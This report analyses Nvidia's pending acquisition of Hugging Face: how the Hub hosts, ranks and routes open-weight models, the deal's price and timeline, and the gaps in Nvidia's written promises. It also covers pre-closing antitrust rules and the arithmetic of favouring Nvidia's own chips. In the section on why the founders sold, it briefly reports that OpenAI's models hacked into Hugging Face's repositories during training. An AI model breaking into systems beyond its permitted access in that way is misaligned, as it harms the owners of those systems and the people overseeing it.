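# Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face: what it means for distributing and governing open-weight AI models

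## What Hugging Face does, what Nvidia agreed to buy, and where the deal stands

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs the main website for publishing and downloading open-weight AI models, which people can copy and run on their own machines. Three French entrepreneurs founded it in 2016. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12,930,300,000. The sale has not closed, so Nvidia does not yet control Hugging Face. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

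So many people get their models from Hugging Face that a change of owner could matter well beyond the two companies. Nvidia's rivals in chipmaking use the site to reach developers. Some of the models on it are hazardous, and somebody has to decide which of those stay up. Many of the most popular models come from China. Nvidia also has the money to make the site bigger and faster, which might bring open-weight models to people who have never used one. An owner's influence over any of this depends on which decisions the owner gets to make.

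### What an open-weight model is

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts billions of these weights until the model's arithmetic turns a question into a useful answer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Users can then download the model to their own servers and customise it, which the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia buys Hugging Face for $13 billion despite OpenAI hacking* contrasts with closed systems.

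Journalists and companies often call such models "open source". "Open-weight" is more accurate, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and training code private.

### One model's route through the Hub

Suppose a university laboratory has trained a language model with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill about 16 gigabytes, and the laboratory does not want to pay for the traffic if thousands of people download them. It opens an account on the Hub, Hugging Face's website and storage service, and creates a repository, which is a folder with a version history like those programmers use for code. It uploads the weights, a small file that describes the model's architecture, and the table that the software uses to cut text into pieces the model can process. Hugging Face stores public models for free within limits that it sets, and scans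 the files for malicious code. The Hub's owner decides who may hold an account, what the content rules forbid, and how much free storage each developer gets.

The laboratory also writes a model card, the page that visitors see first. The card describes what the model is for, how the laboratory trained and tested it, and where it fails, though the laboratory can leave most of this blank. The top of the card has structured labels for properties such as language, task and licence. Hugging Face designs these labels and decides which become search filters, so users can filter only by properties the site has labels for.

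The laboratory chooses the model's licence. It can use a standard one such as Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, or write its own with limits on commercial or harmful uses. It can also gate the model, so that people have to log in, accept terms or wait for approval before downloading it. Hugging Face provides the gating mechanism, and the laboratory usually decides whether to use it. But the Hub's owner can also require a gate that the laboratory did not want, or hide or remove the model. These decisions by the owner, along with warning labels, make up the Hub's moderation.

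The site hosts millions of models, so few people will come across any particular model by accident. The Hub's model list is sorted by default by "trending", a measure of recent interest whose formula Hugging Face sets, though visitors can re-sort it by downloads, likes or date. A place near the top brings a model more visitors, whose downloads and likes can help keep it there. Ranking is therefore one of the owner's stronger ways to influence which models people use, and it doesn't require banning any.

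Most users load a model by writing a line or two of code with its name in it, and a software library fetches the files from the Hub. The best known of these libraries is Transformers, which Hugging Face maintains. Transformers needs code for each model architecture it supports, so when a laboratory invents a new one, somebody has to write that code and Hugging Face's maintainers have to accept it before the model will load in the ordinary way. For this reason Eric Hartford, who created an open-weight model called Dolphin, called the library "the gatekeeper for model releases" in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*. "Gatekeeper" is a little strong, because Transformers is open source, so anyone may copy and change it, and a laboratory can ship its own loading code with its weights. Still, the maintainers influence how soon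 a new model runs smoothly, and on which accelerators (AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others).

Once a user has downloaded the files, the owner no longer controls that copy. The downloaded model will keep working even if Hugging Face deletes the repository.

Many users then modify the models they download. One might train the laboratory's model further on medical texts. Another might compress it from sixteen bits per parameter to four, which shrinks it from 16 gigabytes to about 4 and lets it run on an ordinary laptop. If they upload the results, these derivative models get their own repositories and model cards, and the Hub links them to the original if their makers name it. When the Hub's owner takes a model down, it must decide whether to remove the derivatives too, which can number in the hundreds and may belong to accounts with no connection to the laboratory.

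Other users have no suitable accelerator and want only a model's answers. The Hub offers them hosted inference (inference means running a trained model). It passes each request to an inference provider, an outside company that runs the model on its own machines. Some providers use Nvidia's chips, while others, such as Cerebras, design their own. Users can name a provider or let the Hub's default rule choose one. Hugging Face writes that rule and decides which providers to admit. It also sells its own hosting, which runs on Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2026) reported a week before the deal became official.

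Outsiders would notice some of these decisions much sooner than others. If Hugging Face removes a model, the developer can see it the same day and complain in public. A small change to the trending formula or the default provider would affect everyone who used the site afterwards, but outsiders might need months of careful measurement to confirm it.

### What the money buys

Nvidia would get Hugging Face's website and storage, its brand, its paying customers, and the staff who maintain its software libraries. It would also be able to see what developers are doing. The models would still belong to the people who made them, who put them on the Hub without being paid.

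Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, wrote in the post announcing the deal, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), that more than 18 million people and more than 200,000 companies use the Hub. He also counted more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, which are mostly small demonstration programs that let visitors try a model in the browser. These are the companies' own figures, published when they had the most reason to make the Hub sound large. They are probably right as counts, but they are weak evidence of activity. The 18 million may include people who opened an account in 2022 and never came back, and the 3 million models include many derivatives and abandoned experiments.

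Nvidia agreed to pay about $11.9 billion to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion into an equity scheme to retain its employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The size of the retention scheme makes sense because anyone can copy Hugging Face's best-known software for free, but the people who maintain it are harder to replace.

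Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that the price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million. It is also nearly three times the company's $4.5 billion valuation in 2023, when it raised $235 million. Nvidia invested in that round, so it already owns a small stake in the company. Its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm also invested, and Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, points out that some of Nvidia's money will therefore go to them.

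Stanciuc calls the purchase by far Nvidia's largest, ahead of the $6.9 billion it paid for the networking company Mellanox. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision*, ranks it second, behind Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq. Both rankings can be right because Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders rather than buying the company outright.

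The price is modest for Nvidia, which took in $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that rate, the price equals about ten days of Nvidia's sales, and Hugging Face's yearly revenue equals less than three hours of them. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to be buying the company for its subscriptions and hosting fees, even if they grow very fast.

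### The reasons each side gave

Explaining the deal, Huang wrote that Nvidia's engineering and infrastructure could make the Hub more reliable and improve its safety, model evaluation and inference services. He also wrote that open weights spread the benefits of AI across companies and countries, and he promised that the Hub would stay open to all models and to rival hardware. Nvidia also has a stake in the Hub as a publisher. According to Huang, it is already the largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

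Reporters and analysts supplied the commercial reasons that Huang left out. Forlini's is the most persuasive. Several of Nvidia's biggest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are designing their own chips so they can buy fewer from Nvidia. A hospital or mid-sized manufacturer that runs an open-weight model will not design its own chips, so the more such organisations adopt open models, the less Nvidia depends on a few very large customers. Fortune suggested a smaller motive. Nvidia has guaranteed computing deals for its customers and could sell unused capacity from those deals through Hugging Face. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Deutscher that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were gaining ground weeks before the technology press reported it, and could plan its chips accordingly. These are all outsiders' inferences, but they explain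 the price better than Hugging Face's revenue does, and none contradicts what Huang wrote.

The timing of Hugging Face's decision to sell is puzzling. In 2025 the company reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion. According to the Financial Times, cited by Forlini, it wanted to protect its independence, since the investment would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder. A year later the founders agreed to sell Nvidia the whole company. According to Huang, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached him.

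In a briefing for reporters on the day of the announcement, Delangue said Hugging Face had turned down many offers over the years, but "this summer the planets aligned" and he and his colleagues became convinced that Nvidia would be "the perfect home". He wants to reach 100 million AI builders within a few years and thinks Nvidia's support will get him there sooner. He did not confirm the $500 million offer, and said past reports about the company's fundraising had sometimes been far from reality.

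This explanation is thin. It accounts for why Hugging Face wanted a rich partner, but not why the founders were willing to give up their independence in 2026 after refusing half a billion dollars to keep it in 2025. Forlini suggests two events that may have helped. Huang had signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, and Hugging Face had become better known after OpenAI's models hacked into its repositories during training. Deutscher also notes reports that Salesforce, whose venture arm led the 2023 funding round, tried to buy the company before Nvidia did. If so, the founders may have been choosing between buyers by the time Delangue approached Huang, with independence already looking less likely, though neither company has said so.

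### Where the deal stands

The main dates so far are these.

- August 2023: Hugging Face raises $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, with Nvidia among the investors.
- 2025: Hugging Face reportedly declines Nvidia's $500 million.
- 22–24 August 2026: Business Insider reports that Hugging Face is fielding takeover interest and that no one has signed an agreement.
- 26 August: The Information (2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.9 billion.
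- 3 September: Nvidia confirms the deal and files its notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission.
- 28 October: Reuters reports that the US Justice Department is looking into the purchase, a story relayed by Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.
- 11 November: Huang resigns, as NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2026) records; he is back as chief executive on 1 December.
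- 4 December: the deal is still awaiting clearance and the target is still the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), which cites Delangue as saying that the changes at the top of Nvidia had not derailed the plan.

Until the deal closes and ownership passes, US law requires the two companies to operate as separate businesses. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large merger to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and then wait, normally for 30 days. If the agency reviewing the deal demands more documents, the wait lasts until 30 days after both sides have substantially complied. A buyer that takes practical control of the target's business during the wait breaks the law even if no shares have changed hands, and the penalty is more than $50,000 a day. Section 1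 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids separate companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, applies until closing, even after the waiting period has ended.

Lawyers call a breach of these rules gun-jumping, and past cases give some idea of what counts as one. In 2006 the chipmaker Qualcomm and Flarion, a wireless company it was buying, paid $1.8 million because their merger agreement required Flarion to get Qualcomm's consent for ordinary business, including new proposals to customers. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million after the buyers halted the target's drilling plans and gained a say in its day-to-day operations before the waiting period ended.

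Under the rules, Nvidia may not at present tell Hugging Face how to rank models on the Hub, which inference providers to admit, what to charge for hosting, or whether to take down a particular model. It may not demand a veto over a routine contract with AMD, and its sales staff should not see what AMD or Intel have told Hugging Face in confidence about unreleased chips. Nvidia may insist that Hugging Face not sell major assets or take on heavy debts before the sale, since a buyer is entitled to roughly the company it agreed to pay for. The two companies may also plan how they will combine, usually by limiting sensitive information to a small separate team, and Nvidia can keep uploading models like any other developer.

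The law does not cover decisions that Hugging Face's managers make on their own with the future owner in mind. They know that Nvidia will probably employ them next year, and staff who stay will share up to $1 billion in equity. A change to the Hub this winter that benefited Nvidia could be lawful, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether the sale had influenced it. If the Hub treats all chipmakers alike until the deal closes, that will not show how it would treat them under Nvidia's ownership.

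## What Nvidia has promised in writing, and what the promises leave out

Outsiders have only Nvidia's own statements about what will happen after the deal closes. Nvidia made them on 3 September in a Form 8-K and in the post on its blog where Huang announced the deal. Companies listed in the US must file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after a major event such as signing a large purchase, usually within four business days.

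Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), part of a site that tracks whether executives keep their word, lists three commitments from the filing: Hugging Face will stay an open platform, model makers and users will still choose which models and datasets to upload and download, and the platform will keep supporting chips from "other silicon vendors". In the blog post, Huang restated these commitments and added a fourth, that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it.

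These are real commitments, and Nvidia could have announced the deal without them. But it could keep all four and still make the Hub heavily favor its own products.

### What conduct would break each promise

Huang wrote that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem", without defining "open". Nvidia would clearly break that promise if it restricted the Hub to its own customers. It is less clear whether Nvidia would break it by making every visitor log in before downloading, or by halving the free storage for developers whose models don't run on its chips. The word "remain" helps a little, because it makes the Hub's practice in September 2026 the standard for comparison. Anyone who wants to apply that standard in 2028 will need to have saved the Hub's terms, prices and default settings in 2026.

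The promise about uploading and downloading has an unwritten exception for the Hub's content rules, which the Hub's owner writes. Hugging Face already removes some of what people upload, and nobody expects Nvidia to start hosting malware. The law creates another exception. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, Nvidia warned investors in the same filing that some groups want stricter controls on open-source AI, that many significant open models come from China, and that new government restrictions could hurt Hugging Face's business. Nvidia would clearly break the promise if it banned a laboratory for competing with Nvidia's own models, but if it removed that laboratory's models under a new safety rule, it could say it had kept the promise, and outsiders would have to work out whether the rule was a pretext.

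"Support" for other chipmakers is vaguer still. It can mean that a rival's chip works, or that it works as well and as soon as Nvidia's does. Suppose a laboratory releases a popular model with a new architecture. Nvidia's engineers have code for their own chips ready that morning, while AMD's version waits six weeks for Hugging Face's maintainers to review it. AMD would still have support, but many developers would have picked their hardware by then. The maintainers would break the promise outright only if they refused AMD's code or deleted what is already there. The filing does not help AMD much because Nvidia named no rival in it, as Inside the Suits points out.

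The fourth promise is the most precise. An outsider could test it in an afternoon by publishing a model and running it through the Hub without using an Nvidia chip. But the promise is also easy to keep, because Nvidia could make its own chips the default, cheapest and best documented option without requiring anyone to use them. Huang also wrote that developers will choose "the clouds and inference service providers they want", which comes closer to a promise of fair competition. That statement covers people who choose a provider, but not those who leave the choice to the Hub's default rule.

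Nvidia set no end date for its promises, but it also has not committed to keeping them for any minimum period. The site Inside the Suits plans to check the promises at closing and again a year later, a schedule it chose itself. Nvidia has not agreed to report anything on either date.

### Who could hold Nvidia to its word

The legal force of a promise depends on where the company made it and to whom. When a promise appears in a securities filing, the law mostly protects investors from false statements. The SEC could sue Nvidia, as could people who bought or sold its shares, but they would have to show that the statement was misleading when Nvidia made it. A 1995 law makes it harder for shareholders to sue over statements about the future. They generally lose if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that it knew the statement was false. A company does not commit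 securities fraud if it sincerely intends in 2026 to support AMD's chips and changes its mind in 2028.

Shareholders who sue also have to show that they lost money. If Nvidia favoured its own chips on the Hub and sold more of them as a result, its shareholders would probably gain. Rival chipmakers and developers whose models had become hard to find would lose, but they cannot sue under these rules unless they have traded Nvidia's shares.

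A blog post has nearly the same standing, because the ban on misleading investors applies to a company's public statements wherever it makes them. Huang made the fourth promise in a signed post on Nvidia's official blog as well as on his own X account. It is therefore as much the company's promise as his, although Inside the Suits separates it from the other three because he made it on X.

The post may be slightly more useful to outsiders than the filing, since Huang addressed part of it to the "millions of builders" who use the site. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Competitors can also sue over false advertising, so AMD might have a case if Nvidia kept advertising the Hub as open to all hardware after that stopped being true. But AMD would need to point to a specific false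 claim, and a judge could easily dismiss "open platform" as ordinary sales talk.

A contract would be stronger, because the other party could sue for breach without proving that Nvidia had meant to deceive anyone. The Energy Mag describes continued open access as one of the terms of the deal. Even if the merger agreement contains such a term, it would be of little use after closing, because Nvidia would then own Hugging Face, the other party to the agreement. The former shareholders would already have been paid, and merger agreements usually bar outsiders from enforcing them.

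Hugging Face has other contracts with chipmakers, inference providers and business customers. These would normally survive a change of owner, and some may guarantee a certain level of treatment, but they are private and they expire. The Hub's terms of service are also a contract with every user. Nvidia could add its four promises to them the day after the deal closes, but companies usually reserve the right to change their terms, so the promises would offer little protection unless Nvidia gave up that right for a fixed number of years.

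Only a regulator could impose conditions that Nvidia could not later drop. The Justice Department can ask a court to block a merger, or it can settle with the companies on terms that a federal judge approves. Such a settlement, called a consent decree, typically lasts about ten years and can include an outside monitor. A company that breaks it can be punished for contempt of court. No decree exists for this purchase, and the department is still asking questions. According to *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?* (Guyot, 2026), they concern the advantage Nvidia could gain over rivals that also use Hugging Face's services. The department could still let the purchase through without conditions.

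That possibility gives Nvidia a good reason to make promises now, since its lawyers can cite them as proof that conditions are unnecessary. Much of that reason disappears once the deal closes. The department can still challenge a completed merger, but Nvidia would know that separating two combined companies is slow and difficult.

### What Nvidia left out

Nvidia's promises cover who may use the Hub and with what hardware. Most of the owner's influence comes from decisions about people who already have access, and Nvidia has promised very little about those decisions. The examples below are hypothetical.

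| Decision | A change that Nvidia could make while claiming to keep all four promises |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Give models tested with Nvidia's software extra weight in the "trending" list |
| Routing | Send requests to providers that use Nvidia chips whenever the user hasn't named one |
| Default settings | Show sample code for Nvidia chips first on every model page |
| Moderation rules | Rewrite the rules on hazardous models, in either direction, without consulting anyone |
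| Pricing | Discount hosting on Nvidia chips, or charge more for storage |
| Use of data | Give Nvidia's sales staff reports on which companies download which models |
| Oversight | Handle every complaint about the above internally |

These gaps don't show that Nvidia plans to make any of these changes. Huang's post takes about three minutes to read, and few companies would put a ranking formula in an announcement like that. An independent Hugging Face could also have made most of the changes, but its users didn't need to worry much about that because the company sold no chips and its investors included several competing chipmakers. Under Nvidia, they would have more reason to want the details in writing.

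The use of data deserves more attention. Ynetnews' *Nvidia's next AI play* and the Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra both say that Nvidia would see early what developers are adopting. Overall download trends are already partly public, but records of what a particular company downloads are far more sensitive. An Nvidia salesperson would want to know, for example, if a carmaker's engineers started downloading versions of a model prepared for AMD's chips. Rival chipmakers may also have to show Hugging Face's maintainers unreleased code if they want a new chip to work on its launch day. After the deal closes, the gun-jumping rules would no longer apply, and rivals would depend mainly on whatever confidentiality agreements they had signed.

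Independent oversight would help with every other row of the table, because outsiders would no longer have to infer the owner's decisions from their effects. Nvidia already has something similar for other risks. It says its board created a committee in November, made up only of independent directors, to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. It has announced no equivalent for the Hub.

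Several observers raised these doubts as soon as the deal became public. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) said the thing to watch was steering by the new owner. Industry analyst Zeus Kerravala wrote in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026) that some analysts and developers worry Nvidia will gradually neglect rival hardware until its own chips are the only practical choice.

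When the question came up on the companies' press call on 3 September, Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, answered that a model's weights are just numbers and that they run on open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which already work with every available accelerator. This is a good answer to the fear that Nvidia could lock models to its chips, because developers can run downloaded weights wherever suitable software exists, and Nvidia doesn't own vLLM or SGLang. But it does little to address the gradual version of the worry. Boitano was describing what happens after a download, while ranking, routing and default settings influence which model a person downloads and whether they download one at all.

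Delangue was blunter: "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it." Forking a project means copying its code and developing the copy separately. Kerravala considers the threat of a fork a stronger check on Nvidia than any promise, because Nvidia is paying for trust and reach and would lose both "the moment the platform tilts".

He is right that the threat of a fork offers more protection than the wording of the filing, at least for the software libraries. If Nvidia let AMD's code in Transformers decay, AMD could pay a few dozen engineers to maintain a rival version. But a fork would not include the Hub's accounts, stored files or visitors. Forking also takes months of unpaid or expensive work, and people have to be angry enough to do it. A blatant exclusion might make them that angry, but a quiet change of default provider probably wouldn't.

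Kerravala also proposes watching three things over the following year: whether optimisation for other chips remains a priority in model cards, whether rival chipmakers still get equal treatment in documentation and integrations, and whether Hugging Face's team keeps the right to decide the Hub's policies. Anyone can check the first two online. The third matters most, but outsiders can't check it unless the companies publish who has the final say.

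### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang, who had made the promises, briefly left Nvidia in November. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November with immediate effect, and Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) and several other reports date the resignation to 12 November, when the company disclosed it. On 23 November Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him, "effective immediately", but EconoTimes reports that he resumed the role on 1 December. Most likely he held the title for a week before returning to work, so Nvidia was formally without him for 12 days and in practice for just under three weeks.

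The text of the promises did not change. Inside the Suits found no mention of Hugging Face in the 12 November filing or the attached press release, and concluded that the three commitments in the September filing still stood. The blog post also still stood, because a company's statements don't lapse when the executive who signed them leaves.

Even so, people had reason to be nervous. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that Huang had personally promised to keep Hugging Face open, and suggested that his exit could raise doubts about whether the strategy would continue. If developers and rivals can't enforce a promise, its value to them depends on the intentions of whoever runs the company, and for those few weeks that was Kress. She was about as reassuring a replacement as they could have hoped for, because the purchase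 fitted an investment strategy she had been outlining herself, as Fortune (2026) had noted in September. An outsider hired to cut costs or get more revenue from each acquisition would have put the promise to a much harder test.

The test was also easy because Nvidia didn't own the Hub in November, so Kress couldn't have broken the promises even if she had wanted to. The episode therefore can't show whether Nvidia will keep them. It does show that the person behind them can suddenly be gone, and the promises are supposed to last much longer than three weeks. Delangue said on the September call that Nvidia's resources let his company think about the next ten years, and Huang, who is 63, may not run Nvidia for that long.

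According to Le Monde Informatique, Delangue wrote on X on 12 November that it was a really sad day, and that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI harder than ever because it was too important to slow down. That pledge was about Hugging Face's own efforts, and Nvidia could overrule it once it owned the company.

The EconoTimes article of 4 December describes the plan in broader terms than Nvidia used in September. It reports that Hugging Face would stay independent and "compute-agnostic", and would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. Huang did not make that last commitment in his post. He promised that other chips would be supported and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's, but Nvidia could keep both promises and still put its own chips first. A binding commitment not to prioritise them would cover ranking, routing and default settings, and would give AMD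 specific grounds for complaint if Nvidia broke it.

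## Whether a chipmaker would gain by favouring its own hardware on the Hub

Nvidia could favour its own chips on the Hub without breaking its promises. Whether it would do so depends mostly on whether that would be profitable. Competition authorities have a standard way to assess this for vertical mergers, in which a company buys another at a different level of the same supply chain. This purchase is largely vertical, since Nvidia makes chips and Hugging Face distributes the models that run on them.

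A vertical merger doesn't remove a competitor, so authorities look for foreclosure, which means using control of something rivals need to weaken or exclude them. Under the European Commission's 2008 guidelines, officials ask whether the merged company could foreclose its rivals (ability), whether it would profit from doing so (incentive), and whether customers would be worse off (effect). The US agencies' 2023 guidelines follow much the same reasoning.

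Suppose a brewery buys most of the pubs in a town. It could stop serving other brewers' beer, but it would profit only if enough drinkers switched to its own beer instead of walking to a pub it doesn't own. Drinkers would suffer only if the other brewers lost so much business that their competition no longer kept prices down. A regulator who wants to block the purchase has to make a plausible case at every step.

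### What Nvidia would be able to do

Refusing AMD's code outright would break a written promise and make the news within hours. Smaller changes, many of them in the software, would be easier to defend.

Transformers runs models quickly by using kernels, short programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a particular kind of chip. If nobody has written a fast kernel for a developer's chip, the library falls back on general code that gives nearly the same answers more slowly. AMD's chips could therefore be slower at each big release even without sabotage by Nvidia.

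Sample code matters too, because developers copy it. Much of it contains the word "cuda", the name of Nvidia's programming platform. AMD's version of PyTorch, the usual framework for running models, accepts the same word, so AMD's customers can often use the code unchanged. People with Intel or Google chips usually have to edit it.

Nvidia could also favour its own hardware through compression formats. Of the several formats that store a weight in four bits, Nvidia's recent chips handle the company's own, NVFP4, directly in hardware, while AMD backs an open one, MXFP4. If the Hub converted every popular model to NVFP4 on release day and left MXFP4 conversions to volunteers, AMD's customers might have to use a larger, slower version of each model for the first week.

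Using the Hub's rankings to favour Nvidia's hardware would work more slowly. If models that Nvidia's engineers had tested rose in the trending list, laboratories would have a reason to tune for Nvidia's chips first, even if they had no hardware preference of their own.

Routing is the most direct way for the Hub's owner to favour its own chips, because every request that the Hub passes to an inference provider is a small sale of computing. The effect of a rule that picks the "fastest" provider depends on how the owner defines fast. Cerebras's chips produce text unusually quickly once they start, so a rule based on words per second would tend to favour them. A rule based on how rarely a provider turns requests away at busy times might favour a large company with thousands of Nvidia chips. Either rule is reasonable, so it would be hard to prove that the owner chose one for its effect on chip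 sales.

If Nvidia could see download records early, it could identify a company that was trying AMD's chips and offer it a discount before AMD's sales staff had arranged a meeting. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat access to rivals' sensitive information as a harm in its own right, partly because rivals who fear such access may stop sharing their plans.

These methods would work best on small and medium-sized users. Meta and OpenAI choose chips after months of testing and negotiation, so code samples would not change their decisions. The methods would also be less effective if users could easily leave the Hub.

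### A worked example

Economists test the incentive with "vertical arithmetic", which compares the profit the merged company would lose in the business it bought with the profit it would gain in its original one. The illustrative example below shows the extra chip sales Nvidia would need to break even, not a forecast of the sales it would win.

If Nvidia favoured its own chips so crudely that every paying customer left Hugging Face, the platform's entire annual revenue of $150 million would disappear. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, and a gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the products) of 74.8%.

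1. Four quarters at that rate make $430.4 billion of data-centre sales a year.
2. Each extra dollar of sales brings in about 74.8 cents of gross profit, so replacing $150 million takes $150 million ÷ 0.748, or about $200.5 million of extra sales.
3. $200.5 million ÷ $430.4 billion is 0.047%.

Nvidia would therefore need to raise its data-centre sales by about 0.047%, or roughly four hours' worth of sales a year.

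The result changes with the assumptions, though not by enough to make the target look difficult.

| Assumption | Extra sales needed per year | Share of the relevant sales |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $200.5 million | 0.047% |
| Gross margin falls to 71% | $211 million | 0.049% |
| Only customers outside the largest cloud and internet companies can be swayed | $200.5 million | 0.11% |
| Nvidia loses the full $12.93 billion purchase price, spread over ten years | $1.73 billion | 0.40% |

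The lower margin is the bottom of Nvidia's forecast range for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's results. The same summary lists sales of $60.1 billion to the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion to all other data-centre customers. The third row uses only the second group's spending because the Hub is more likely to influence those customers. The last row is the harshest case. Nvidia is paying mainly for the Hub's reach and reputation, and mismanagement could destroy both.

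The example treats all of Hugging Face's revenue as profit, although the company would save some costs if its customers left, and it applies a company-wide margin to data-centre chips. It ignores interest, legal penalties and the cost of the favouritism. It also assumes that Nvidia has spare chips to sell. If Nvidia already sells every chip it can get made, a new customer won through the Hub would only take chips from an existing one, so the incentive would be weak during a shortage. It would strengthen once supply caught up. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, which shows that it expects to sell far more chips.

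Even in the harshest row of the table, Nvidia could make up for lost Hugging Face income with less than half a percent more sales, so that income is unlikely to stop it from favouring its own hardware. The largest omission from the table is the effect on demand for open-weight models. If anything restrains Nvidia, it will be the fear that weaker demand for these models would reduce its chip sales.

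### Why Nvidia might treat its rivals fairly

That fear is well founded. Models and chips are complements, so when one becomes cheaper or better, demand for the other rises. A games console sells better when it has more games, whoever makes them. In the post announcing the deal, Huang argued that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced capabilities without training every model from scratch. Those organisations need accelerators to run what they build, and most open-weight models already run on Nvidia's.

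Before it announced the deal, Nvidia had told investors in its results for the previous quarter that demand for its chips was accelerating, and quoted Huang listing "a thriving open-model ecosystem" among the reasons (NVIDIA, 2026). In *Nvidia postQ*, written the day after the announcement, S&P Global analyst Harshvardhan Kyal expects the purchase to help Nvidia diversify and align itself with both open and closed platforms (Kyal, 2026). On that view, Nvidia would gain more from a Hub that everyone uses than from one that drives AMD's customers away.

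The latest sales figures loosely fit this view. Data-centre sales to customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies grew 195% in a year, against 110% for data-centre sales as a whole. These customers include hospitals and manufacturers that may run open-weight models. They also include specialist cloud companies that rent chips to the makers of closed models, so open weights can't explain all of the growth.

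Nvidia's dominance might protect its rivals for now. Suppose, for illustration, that of every $100 people spend on accelerators to run open-weight models, Nvidia gets $90 and its rivals get $10. If favouritism annoyed enough people to shrink total spending by 1%, Nvidia would lose about 90 cents. To win that back, it would have to take about 9% of its rivals' sales. More generally, if Nvidia's share is *s* and total spending shrinks by a fraction *k*, Nvidia breaks even only if it captures about *k* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) of its rivals' sales.

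If Nvidia's share fell to 60%, the same 1% shrinkage would cost it 60 cents, and it would need to take only 1.5% of its rivals' sales to recover. Nvidia's incentive to favour its own chips would therefore grow as its rivals caught up. This is a problem for regulators, because they will judge the deal on market shares in 2026 and 2027, but Nvidia could own the Hub for decades. A dominant company might also favour its own chips early, to stop its rivals from reaching 40%.

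Both calculations assume that users notice the favouritism and dislike it, but few people will abandon a website because the code sample for one chip comes first. If total spending doesn't shrink, Nvidia gains from every sale it takes from a rival, however large its share already is. Nvidia has good commercial reasons to spend heavily on making the Hub bigger for everyone and to give its own chips the fastest kernels and the best documentation, and it will most likely do both.

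Vertical mergers can also lower prices. Hugging Face adds a markup for hosting to what it pays for computing on Nvidia's chips. A company that earned money from both chips and hosting could cut that markup and still profit from the extra chips people used. This would help customers but hurt other companies that sell hosting.

### Which facts would decide it

The most important fact to establish is how much the Hub's default provider influences where people buy computing, and Hugging Face could measure this itself. It could switch the default for a random 1% of requests and count how many users switched back. The default would have little influence if most of them did, but if almost nobody did, even a small change to the routing rule could move a lot of business. The company would also need to follow those users for months, because Nvidia's main interest is whether they later rent or buy its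 chips.

Outsiders would also need to know whether Nvidia has chips to spare and how much open-weight inference already runs on rival chips, a figure most providers don't publish.

Nvidia's own estimates would be the most useful evidence. Its managers must have given the board some reason for paying 86 times revenue. They may have expected the whole accelerator market to grow, or expected to keep customers who would otherwise have gone to AMD, and the high price is consistent with either. Investigators can demand the documents, and a spreadsheet Nvidia's staff made before anyone worried about regulators would be better evidence than any public statement.

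Even if Nvidia could favour its own hardware on the Hub and had reason to, its established rivals might not suffer much. According to 鲍's article *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, AMD has agreements worth billions of dollars with AI laboratories and cloud operators, and Broadcom is developing specialised processors with Google. Losing some of the Hub's users would do these companies only minor harm. A start-up with a new chip would be more exposed, because it needs thousands of developers to try its hardware before a large customer will take it seriously. The case for harm is therefore stronger for future competitors than for AMD, but it is also harder to prove, because some of those companies don't exist yet.

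### The Justice Department's inquiry

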